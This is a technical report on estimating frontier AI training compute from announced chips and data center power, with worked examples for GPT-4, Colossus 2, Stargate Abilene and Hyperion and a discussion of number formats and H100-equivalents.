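# Estimating AI Training Compute from Announced Cluster Capacity

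## What the calculation multiplies together

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation, usually a multiplication or addition, on floating-point numbers, the form in which computers store decimals. Most outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2.1e25 (2.1 × 10^25) FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020.

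People want to estimate training compute early because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because some legal duties depend on it. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable, and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that a developer typically knows a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining begins. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Anyone who wants earlier notice has to look at data center construction, since a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build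 and companies tend to announce such projects early.

But companies announce equipment, either as a site's power in gigawatts or as a number of chips. For example, Tom's Hardware reported that Elon Musk has set his company xAI the goal of bringing the equivalent of 50 million Nvidia H100 chips online within five years. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one H100. Training compute can't be calculated from such a number alone, because the same chips can answer users' requests, run experiments or train several models at once. When a company announces a site, it may not yet have decided which models to train there, on how many of the chips or for how long. According to Erben and colleagues, developers don't usually report training compute afterwards either.

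### The formula

The conversion from equipment to training compute is a product of six factors:

**training compute = chips × peak speed × single-run share × run length × MFU × goodput**

| Factor | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | AI processors installed and working at the site, or in the company's whole fleet | a count |
| Peak speed | The most operations per second that one chip can reach on paper, in a stated number format and without sparsity | FLOP/s per chip |
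| Single-run share | The fraction of those chips that works on one training run while it lasts | between 0 and 1 |
| Run length | Calendar time from the start to the end of the run | seconds (86,400 in a day) |
| Model FLOP utilization (MFU) | The operations that the model's training mathematically requires, divided by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time | between 0 and 1 |
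| Goodput | The fraction of the run's calendar time that goes into training progress the developer keeps, after failures, restarts and repeated work | between 0 and 1 |

Multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each gives the cluster's theoretical speed. The single-run share reduces this to the part used to train one model. MFU and goodput then reduce it to the speed achieved in practice, and multiplying by the run length gives the total compute. The peak speed must specify the number format and whether the arithmetic is sparse, because manufacturers list several figures for the same chip. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and Nvidia also quotes speeds for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the hardware uses a pattern of zeros to skip calculations.

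Most published versions of the formula are shorter. Erben and colleagues multiply the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration and the utilization, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the same four terms. These versions suit a past run, where the chip count is the number of chips that took part. An announced count covers a site or a company, so the formula here adds the single-run share. It also makes goodput a separate term because sources differ on where they count losses from broken hardware. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, treat poor reliability as lowering MFU. An estimator who uses a utilization figure that already includes these losses should set goodput to 1 to avoid counting them twice.

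In this report, the total covers the final training run, which includes pretraining and post-training (the later stage, now largely reinforcement learning, that refines the model), but not earlier experiments. If the stages differ in chips, speed or utilization, the formula applies to each separately, and the total is the sum of the results. Legal totals can be larger. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) also include the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data that it keeps private, including discarded samples. They exclude evaluations of the model and work that improves the model only through what people learn from it.

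### GPT-4 as an illustration

OpenAI has not published the inputs for GPT-4, but rumored values have circulated since 2023. They put the run on 20,000 to 25,000 A100 chips, the Nvidia generation before the H100, for about three months. An A100 has a peak speed of about 0.3e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. With a chip count in the middle of the range and a utilization of 40%, the formula gives:

22,500 chips × 0.3e15 FLOP/s × 1 × 7.9e6 seconds × 0.40 × 1 ≈ 2.1e25 FLOP

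The single-run share is 1 because the rumored count includes only chips used to train GPT-4. Goodput is 1 because the 40% is an average over the whole three months, including interruptions. The result is 1.9e25 FLOP with 20,000 chips and 2.4e25 FLOP with 25,000.

Patel and Nishball give 2.15e25 FLOP, on about 20,000 A100s over 90 to 100 days, and Epoch AI lists 2.1e25 in its inventory of models above the EU threshold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Patel and Nishball's total, run length and peak cluster speed of 6.28e18 FLOP/s imply a utilization of 40 to 44%, so the 40% used in the calculation above is close to the utilization already implicit in their total. Epoch AI's figure also rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. Its documentation, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, uses GPT-4 as the example of a "speculative" entry, a class for which it allows an error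 of up to 31 times in either direction. The rumored ranges alone would produce a far smaller error, so this allowance is best read as a warning that the rumors themselves may be wrong.

### Counting operations instead

There is a second way to estimate training compute, which needs no information about hardware. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so running the model forward costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, another 4 FLOP. Hence:

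**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. GPT-4 is supposedly one of them. According to the leak summarized in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), it has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, uses two of them at a time, and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Six times 222 billion times 13 trillion is 1.7e25 FLOP, and including the parameters that every token passes through raises this somewhat. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4e26, about eight times too much. The result of 1.7e25 is close to the hardware-based estimate of 2.1e25, but the leaked details came from an earlier SemiAnalysis report, so the comparison only tests whether one account is consistent with itself.

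Counting operations is usually the better method for finished models whose developers disclose the details. Epoch AI prefers it because an estimate from hardware normally has to assume a utilization rate. The simple counting formula is also accurate enough. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8e25 FLOP from the formula with 4.06e25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. They also cite earlier work in which the hardware and counting methods typically agreed and never differed by more than a factor of two, even where some inputs were guesses.

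Outsiders can't calculate a future model's training compute from its parameters and tokens, because the developer may not have chosen them yet and would probably keep them secret if it had. The developer can do the calculation from its own plans before training starts. Guessing the model's size from the compute its developer will have, in order to estimate that compute, would be circular. Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2 on models whose compute was known, but this also requires a model to test. Buildings, power connections and chip orders are visible earlier, so forecasts start from hardware.

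### Why ratios matter more than percentage points

Because the calculation multiplies its inputs, doubling any input doubles the result. An input's uncertainty is therefore better measured by the ratio of its highest plausible value to its lowest than by the width of its range in percentage points. Suppose utilization is between 30% and 50%, which Epoch AI gives as the typical range for large runs, and the single-run share is between 10% and 30%. Both ranges are 20 points wide, but the first can change the result by a factor of 1.7 and the second by a factor of 3.

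The ranges for real inputs can be wide. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in 2025, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days, with each range spanning the 10th to 90th percentiles. The high values are 2.5 and 1.8 times the low ones. Combined with the ratio of 1.7 for utilization, this makes the product of the high values 7.6 times that of the low ones.

It would be unlucky for every input to err in the same direction, so 7.6 overstates the uncertainty. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the ratios r₁, r₂, … combine into an overall ratio R as follows:

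ln R = √[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + …]

For these three inputs R is about 3.4. Because of the squaring, the input with the widest range contributes most of the uncertainty. Knowing the utilization exactly would reduce R only to 3.0, while knowing the number of chips exactly would reduce it to 2.2. An estimator with limited time should work on the input with the largest ratio, which is often not the one with the most published measurements. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but a company that gets more chips than expected may finish sooner, in which case the errors in chip count and training time partly cancel.

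Past growth in training compute is also the product of several factors. Epoch AI found that since 2018 the number of chips in large runs grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year, the length of the runs by 1.5 and the speed of each chip by 1.4. Utilization contributed a factor of perhaps 1.1, though the data on this are limited. A projection based only on chip counts would miss much of that growth.

### Two common mistakes

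FLOP measures a total number of operations and FLOP/s measures a speed, but the two are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for both. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's explanation of the EU rules, mistakenly defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second". For GPT-4, the cluster's speed is 6.28e18 FLOP/s and the model's total is 2.15e25 FLOP. Dividing a total by a speed is a good check on both. Here it gives 3.4 million seconds, or 40 days at the cluster's theoretical peak speed, which fits a run of 90 to 100 days at a utilization of a little over 40%. Some older papers state totals in petaFLOP/s-days, a valid unit because it multiplies a speed by a time. One petaFLOP/s-day equals 8.64e19 FLOP.

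Unit prefixes also cause errors. Tom's Hardware described Musk's plan under the heading "50 ExaFLOPS for AI training". Fifty million chips at 1e15 FLOP/s each would provide 5e22 FLOP/s, or 50,000 exaFLOP/s, which is a thousand times the figure in the heading.

The other mistake is to treat a site's capacity as a forecast of how it will be used. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month, or about 70 in the time the original took, for a total of about 1.5e27 FLOP. Lee writes that larger sites let laboratories increase the number and scale of both experiments and final training runs, and does not claim that a model trained with 1.5e27 FLOP is coming. Patel and Nishball made a similar calculation for a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could deliver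 about 6e26 FLOP in 100 days with 8-bit numbers.

Calculations like these measure capacity. They set the single-run share to 1, explicitly or implicitly, and take the run length as given. A forecaster has to justify a value for each of the six factors, and two of them, the single-run share and the run length, depend mainly on how a company chooses to use its machines. A company that acquires more chips may not use them all to train one larger model. In June 2024, Patel and Nishball observed that OpenAI had acquired more compute since GPT-4 but had directed most of it to smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

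## From announced gigawatts to installed chips on a given date

The first factor in the formula is the number of chips. When a company announces a site's power instead, two divisions turn that figure into a chip count:

**installed chips = facility power ÷ peak PUE ÷ IT watts per chip**

Facility power is the most the whole site can draw, including cooling and electrical losses. IT power is the part available to servers and networking, and peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. IT watts per chip covers the chip and its share of all the other computing equipment. Dividing 1 GW of facility power by a peak PUE of 1.2, and then by 2,090 W per chip, gives about 400,000 chips. Most of the serious errors come from misunderstanding the announced figure or attaching it to the wrong date.

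### What the announced figure means

A figure in gigawatts can mean facility power, IT power or a total that a company hopes to reach years later. Epoch AI notes that grid connection requests and announcements of a "gigawatt campus" sometimes give facility power, and often give the planned total rather than the capacity already running.

Planned totals need the largest correction. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers 377 projects of more than 100 MW that companies proposed between 2021 and 2025. The institute, which certifies data centers, expects companies to build half of these projects, and half of the completed ones to reach their planned capacity. It concludes that only 25% of the planned power will come into use. This assumes that sites which fall short of their plans contribute nothing, so 25% is probably too low even if both estimates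 are right. The correction is still large, since the institute considers 51% of the projects proposed from 2021 to 2024 canceled, stalled, delayed or uncertain.

Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is going ahead, but its projected capacity at the end of 2029 is roughly a third of the announced figure. Uptime Institute lists the site at 7,000 MW. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion*, updated on November 27, 2026, projects 2,064 MW of IT power at the end of 2029, or about 2,500 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. An estimator who starts from this kind of projection shouldn't also apply the institute's discount, because Epoch AI only includes planned sites where construction has begun and completion is reasonably likely.

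If the figure describes capacity that already exists, the estimator still has to decide whether it means facility power or IT power. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, but didn't define the term. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% probability to IT power, partly because technology companies quote it more often and partly because 1.9 GW of facility power would mean OpenAI had only a little over 1 million H100-equivalents (H100e), which seems low. If the 1.9 GW is IT power, the estimate is 1.74 million H100e. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing is 1.64 million, but its 90% interval starts at 1.14 million, so it doesn't rule out facility power.

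SpaceX's disclosures are harder to interpret. SpaceX, which now owns xAI and calls it SpaceXAI, reported a "nameplate compute capacity" of 1.0 GW on March 31, 2026, for its two Colossus data centers around Memphis. For early April, Epoch AI estimates IT power of 340 MW at Colossus 1 and 490 MW at Colossus 2, or 830 MW in total. SpaceX's figure is 1.2 times that total, as expected if it refers to facility power. It could equally refer to IT power if the outside estimates are a sixth too low.

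The next step is to divide facility power by peak PUE, which gives IT power. Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has evidence about the particular site. A gigawatt of facility power therefore leaves 833 MW for computing at a hyperscaler's site and 714 MW at another operator's. Published PUE figures are usually averages, calculated from energy use over a period. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, and the average for data centers of 30 MW or more is about 1.44. Peak PUE is probably a little higher than the average, because cooling takes more power on hot days. For all 99 sites in its database, Epoch AI estimates 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

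According to Epoch AI, large AI data centers typically consume 60% to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance. The next step uses peak watts per chip, so dividing a site's average consumption by that figure would undercount the chips.

### Watts per chip and chips per gigawatt

A chip's own rated power covers only part of what it needs. Its server also contains ordinary processors, memory and networking, and other IT equipment stands outside the AI servers. Epoch AI therefore starts with the power of a complete server, divides it by the number of AI chips inside, and multiplies the result by an "IT overhead" of 1.14. For the GB200, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the calculation is:

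1,833 W × 1.14 ≈ 2,090 W per chip

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W ≈ 480,000 chips per gigawatt of IT power

The same steps give the other Nvidia rows in the table. For Trainium2, Amazon's own AI chip, the estimate is for IT power directly.

| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | Chips per GW of IT power | Chips per GW of facility power, peak PUE 1.2 | Chips per GW of facility power, peak PUE 1.4 |
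|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,275 W | 1,453 W | 690,000 | 570,000 | 490,000 |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 480,000 | 400,000 | 340,000 |
| GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 450,000 | 380,000 | 320,000 |
| Trainium2 | not given | about 871 W | 1,150,000 | 960,000 | 820,000 |

The overhead of 1.14 is the weakest number in this calculation. Epoch AI took it from conversations with experts and a reference design for GB200 servers, and applies it to every type of chip. Epoch AI's 90% range for the overhead is 1.00 to 1.35, which implies between 400,000 and 550,000 GB200 chips per gigawatt of IT power.

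An independent estimate puts 730,000 to 930,000 compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, in a gigawatt. Each GB200-generation chip has two, so this is 365,000 to 465,000 chips, or 2,150 to 2,740 W per chip. The table's 2,090 W is just below that range. Adding cooling and losses at a peak PUE of 1.2 raises it to about 2,510 W, near the middle. The two estimates therefore agree well if the die count refers to facility power. If it refers to IT power, the table's figure gives 3% to 31% more chips per gigawatt than the independent estimate.

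Figures for other manufacturers are less certain. Where Epoch AI lacks server data, it multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server and the IT overhead. This factor again comes from the GB200 design. Amazon hasn't published official power specifications for Trainium2, so the 871 W is an estimate based on its data centers. At that power, the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips Amazon said it had deployed by early 2026 would need about 1.2 GW of IT power. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI gives only a fleet average of about 1,009 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Its list of Nvidia servers ends with the GB300, the generation before Rubin. An estimator could multiply Rubin's rated power by 1.74, but this assumes that Rubin servers divide their power between chips and other equipment as GB200 servers do.

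A gigawatt can run more chips of one type than another and still provide less computing capacity. A gigawatt of IT power can run 2.4 times as many Trainium2 chips as GB200s, but the Trainium2 chips provide about 750 H100e per megawatt and the GB200s about 1,210 (both at 8-bit speeds). According to Epoch AI, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which runs Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, has 1,037 MW of IT power and a capacity of 0.82 million H100e. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which uses Nvidia chips, has less power (824 MW) but more capacity (1.02 million H100e). Capacity per megawatt is lower still at Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 MW, or 480 H100e per megawatt.

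An estimator therefore needs to know which chips a site has, but operators often don't disclose this. In most cases Epoch AI infers the chip type from what the company was buying about a quarter before the site opened. It assumes Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft building that opened in the second quarter of 2025, and a mixture of the two latest TPU generations for a Google building that opened in early 2026. For buildings that will open in 2028, an estimator also has to guess how efficient that year's chips will be.

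### What "GB200" counts

Some companies announce the number of chips, which makes the power calculation unnecessary, but these counts can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" combines two B200 processors with a conventional processor, and the GB200 NVL72 is a rack-sized server with 36 superchips, or 72 B200s. "50,000 GB200s" could therefore mean 50,000 or 100,000 B200s, and "50,000 GB200 NVL72s", taken literally, would mean 3.6 million. In Epoch AI's experience, people in the industry who write something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s. The table above uses this interpretation.

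We can use a site's power to check which unit a chip count refers to. The first phase of Colossus 2 had 110,000 "GB200s". At 2,090 W per processor, 110,000 processors would need 230 MW, 110,000 superchips 460 MW, and 110,000 racks more than 16 GW. Epoch AI puts the site at 239 MW of IT power in October 2025, so the "GB200s" must be processors. In August 2025, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers with a capacity of about 200 MW, which it considered enough for roughly 110,000 chips. That is 1,820 W per chip, close to the server power alone. At 2,090 W, which includes the 14% overhead, 200 MW would support only about 96,000 chips.

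The peak speed in the formula has to be for the same unit that the estimator counts. Multiplying a count of processors by the speed of a superchip doubles the result.

### How outsiders estimate a site's power

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and most large AI sites have cooling equipment outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

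**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment must also remove. Multiplying the IT power by peak PUE gives the facility power. For a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, the model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a cooling water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, or 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion.

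Permits also help estimate the power capacity of unfinished sites. Data centers have diesel backup generators, which pollute the air, so operators normally need an air quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough generators to cover the site's peak demand. But some install far fewer, which Epoch AI finds is increasingly common at the largest AI sites, so an estimate based on generator capacity alone can be much too low. Applications may also include blueprints and the number of planned buildings, but plans can change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. Satellite images show what a company has built, but give a less precise estimate of its power capacity.

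Epoch AI trusts a known chip count more than either method. Multiplying the count by the IT watts per chip gives an estimate of IT power, and comparing this with the cooling estimate checks both estimates.

Judging by product specifications alone, the cooling model could be off by a factor of two in either direction, because the same unit can run at different operating points. The model was nearly exact at the two sites where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. Against less direct evidence, such as IT power calculated from chip counts, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. However, Epoch AI had used these reference values to adjust the model, so the comparison isn't an independent test. Overall, Epoch AI judges that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which means 714 to 1,400 MW for an estimate of 1,000 MW. The high end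 of that range is 1.96 times the low end, a wider range than the factor of 1.7 for utilization in the previous section.

Stargate Abilene is one of the best-documented sites, yet the highest estimate of its power is 1.37 times the lowest. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building, some reported directly and others calculated from cooling equipment or chips, and they range from 139 to 190 MW. It settled on 147 MW. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 105 MW of IT power, or about 50,000 GB200 chips per building. The 190 MW estimate would give 65,000.

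Colossus 2 generates much of its own electricity, which allows a different check, against its generating capacity. *Colossus 1 & 2*, by the energy-data company Cleanview, gives about 1,300 MW of generating capacity there, with more under construction, alongside satellite images from May 2026. Epoch AI estimates 946 MW of IT power for the site in June, which corresponds to between 1,135 and 1,324 MW of facility power. The capacity figure falls within that range, but this is weak confirmation because a site that makes its own power needs some spare capacity and may install generators before it needs them.

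The factor of 1.4 doesn't cover every mistake. When Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater Wisconsin, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW for a single building, which it rejected as unrealistic for a building that size. A less extreme error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, but they can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Some sites are also missing from the database, which covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026 (90% range: 30% to 79%), although its researchers have looked hardest for the largest sites.

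### Matching the chips to the dates of the run

A training run can only use chips that are working during the run. Large sites open in phases, sometimes a few months apart, so a single capacity figure can be badly wrong for most of a run. Epoch AI's timeline for Colossus 2 lists 239 MW of IT power from October 2025, 490 MW from early April 2026 and 946 MW from mid-June. These figures correspond to about 0.28, 0.56 and 1.11 million H100 equivalents.

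Suppose a developer had started a 180-day training run there on January 15, 2026, with every chip on the site available to it. The site would have been at its smallest capacity for 81 days of the run, at the next for 70 and at the largest for 29. If the run could use new chips as soon as they started working, its time-weighted average capacity would have been 0.52 million H100e. If it had used only the chips it started with, it would have had 0.28 million. Using the June figure for the whole run would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.1 in the first case and 4 in the second.

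Chips also take time to start working after a company buys them. Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its use, with a median of about one quarter, but says it lacks detailed evidence. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months, and later cut this to weeks. New hardware can take longer. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after the servers arrived.

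The delay before chips begin operating matters most for announcements of chips bought or owned, especially when a fleet is growing quickly, because recent purchases then make up much of the total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, only about 69% of Google's AI chips and about 74% of Meta's were in operation. A count of installed chips already accounts for this delay, so it needs no further deduction.

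For buildings still under construction, Epoch AI assumes that operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment isn't in place by then, Epoch AI postpones the estimated date until there is evidence of both. Companies' own opening dates aren't always comparable, because some count a site as operational when it first draws power for its equipment and others when a computing cluster comes online.

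Errors in dates can matter as much as errors in power. Epoch AI expects 80% of its opening dates to be within six months of the true date. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site had grown by a factor of 3.3 per year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. At that rate, a six-month error changes the expected size of the largest site by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.4 for a typical error in power. The growth rate is also uncertain. It rests on ten observations, and Epoch AI got rates from 2.3 to 5.1 when it randomly varied the dates and capacities to reflect their likely errors.

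Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity, mainly because newer chips do more calculations per watt. The record for IT power has grown by a factor of 2.3 per year since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who extends this trend and converts it to computing capacity using the efficiency of today's chips will underestimate future capacity.

### How forecasts for particular sites have changed

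Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave the month in which each of five sites would probably reach 1 GW of facility power. Readers can check these forecasts against later estimates. One gigawatt of facility power corresponds to 833 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 714 MW at 1.4.

| Site | Forecast month for 1 GW of facility power | Later estimates of IT power |
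|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 626 MW in February, 910 MW in late March |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 490 MW in April, 946 MW in June |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, "borderline" | 636 MW in June and still 636 MW in the latest estimate |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 493 MW in May, 676 MW in the latest estimate |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | 421 MW in May, 824 MW by early November |

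New Carlisle passed the mark about two months late and Colossus 2 between two and four months late. Abilene, where a peak PUE of 1.4 fits the evidence, had passed it by early November. Fairwater Atlanta and Prometheus hadn't reached it in Epoch AI's latest estimates. Some of these apparent delays may reflect corrections to the power estimates rather than slow construction, especially at Fairwater Atlanta, where the forecast was marginal from the start. But none of the sites was clearly early. For a run planned near a site's opening date, it would be prudent to allow for several months' delay.

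The forecasts for Colossus 2 moved in both directions. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, put it at 1.11 million, rising to 1.82 million in the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI still estimated its power at 946 MW in early November 2026, but has since raised the estimate to 1,246 MW, with 1.48 million H100e. The November 2025 forecast was therefore about right for the end of 2026, but 26% too high for most of the second half of the year. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to go much beyond 1.1 million H100e before the second half of 2027, but Colossus 2 has already done so.

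The first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin was nearly on time, but the expected completion date for the whole site slipped. Epoch AI originally expected the first buildings to start operating in March 2026 and the full site to be running by September 2027. Its later timeline has the first phase operating in April 2026, but its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts completion in the second quarter of 2028. A training run planned for late 2027 would have lost much of its expected capacity.

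The projected final size of Hyperion has hardly changed in a year. In the forecast of November 2025 it was 5 million H100e, with a first phase in January 2028 and no clear date for the rest. In the update of November 27, 2026, it was 5.24 million, reached in the last quarter of 2029. Epoch AI's June 2026 projection of 3.7 million is lower because it is for January 2028, before the site is complete. That is the relevant projection for a run in 2028, but a delay of a few months could leave a run early in that year with no capacity at Hyperion.

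The Hyperion forecast also depends heavily on future hardware. Dividing 5.24 million H100e by 2,064 MW gives about 2,540 H100e per megawatt, 2.1 times the figure for GB200s. The same buildings filled with GB200s would provide only about 2.5 million H100e. So more than half of the projected capacity comes from expected improvements in chips, which satellite images of the site can't confirm.

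## Choosing the number format and the peak speed

The next input to the formula is each chip's peak speed. A recent AI chip has several peak speeds because it can do arithmetic on numbers of different lengths. The relevant formats are BF16, FP8 and FP4, which store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits respectively. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they take less circuitry to multiply and less data to move, so a chip can do more operations in each clock cycle. Four bits have only 16 possible patterns, so a 4-bit format such as Nvidia's NVFP4 groups numbers into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block.

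Advertised speeds may also include a doubling for sparsity. Nvidia's chips can skip half the multiplications if at least two of every four values in one of the inputs are zero. A model in training doesn't normally have this pattern, so an estimator needs the "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping. On its H100 product page, Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for BF16 and 3,958 trillion for FP8, both with an asterisk. According to a footnote in the chip's data sheet, the speeds are half as high without sparsity.

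The table gives dense speeds in FLOP/s per chip. For the GB200 and GB300, a chip is one processor, not a superchip with two.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | FP8 speed ÷ BF16 speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.99e15 | 1.98e15 | none listed | 2 |
| GB200 | 2.5e15 | 5e15 | 10e15 | 2 |
| GB300 | 2.5e15 | 5e15 | 15e15 | 2 |
| Rubin | 4e15 | 17.5e15 | 35e15 | 4.4 |

The GB200 row comes from Nvidia's figures for the superchip, divided by two because each superchip has two GPUs, and by two again where the figure assumes sparsity. The results match the dense speeds SemiAnalysis lists. According to Nvidia's rack specifications, the GB300 is faster than the GB200 only in FP4, so its peak for an FP8 run is no higher.

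Nvidia's Rubin page gives dense speeds for BF16, FP8 and 4-bit training, so halving those figures would be a mistake. Only the figure for 4-bit inference (running a finished model) is sparse, at 50e15 operations per second. Halving even that one gives 25e15, well below the stated dense speed of 35e15. Rubin is 8.8 times as fast as the H100 on dense FP8 speeds, but only 4.4 times as fast on headline figures, because the H100's is sparse. For Rubin, "8-bit" must also mean floating-point numbers, because the chip manages only 0.25e15 operations per second with 8-bit integers. Nvidia's June 2026 data sheet describes all these values as preliminary upper limits.

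### Two meanings of "H100-equivalent"

Forecasters often give capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), but they don't all define the unit the same way. Epoch AI adds up the 8-bit speed of a site's chips and divides by 1.979e15 FLOP/s, the dense FP8 speed of an H100. All the H100e figures for sites in the previous section use this definition. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, converts H100-equivalents to FLOP at about 1e15 FLOP/s each, the 16-bit speed of an H100.

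Dean's formal definition is less clear about the format. It uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export controls that multiplies speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits. An H100's TPP is about 15,800 with either 16-bit numbers (989.5 × 16) or 8-bit ones (1,979 × 8). For any chip whose FP8 speed is exactly twice its BF16 speed, the two formats give the same TPP and therefore the same number of H100e.

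A site with 40,000 GB200s, which are Blackwell chips, has about 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) whether the unit is defined by FP8 or BF16 speed. An H100's peak speed is twice as high in FP8, so the site's peak is 2e20 FLOP/s in FP8 and 1e20 in BF16. At the same utilization, using the FP8 figure doubles the projected compute of a training run.

For Rubin, the number of H100e also depends on the definition. Nvidia says a 100 MW site holds 40,000 Rubin chips, with a total speed of 7e20 FLOP/s in FP8 or 1.6e20 in BF16. That is 354,000 H100e by Epoch AI's definition and about 160,000 at 16-bit speeds. Multiplying 354,000 by 1e15 FLOP/s gives 3.5e20, which isn't the site's speed in either format. The definition affects growth rates too. Replacing each GB200 with a Rubin chip multiplies capacity by 3.5 in 8-bit terms but only 1.6 in 16-bit terms.

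Whether Dean's forecast was too optimistic about Rubin depends on the number format. The forecast, written in April 2025 before Nvidia's final figures came out, puts Rubin at 6e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.5 times the speed Nvidia now gives. If Dean had assumed the usual doubling for 8-bit numbers, the prediction would have been 12e15 FLOP/s, about 30% below Nvidia's 8-bit figure.

The same organization may also use both 8-bit and 16-bit speeds. Epoch AI's site database counts 8-bit operations, but Lee used 16-bit speeds when comparing Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site with GPT-4, to match GPT-4's training. With 8-bit speeds and the same utilization, the estimate would rise from 23 GPT-4-sized runs per month to 46.

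### Which formats developers use

Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because, to the best of its knowledge, most frontier training runs use FP8 without sparsity. Outsiders can't easily check this. For *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI searched technical reports and code for the number formats of 837 notable models and could identify the format of only 272. It couldn't determine the format of many recent high-profile models.

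That analysis described FP8 training as just emerging and suggested it could become standard by around 2028. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Epoch AI's view of frontier runs, because the first models trained in a new format have tended to be those with unusually large training compute. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) still calls BF16 standard practice, but describes FP8 as essential for training large mixture-of-experts models efficiently.

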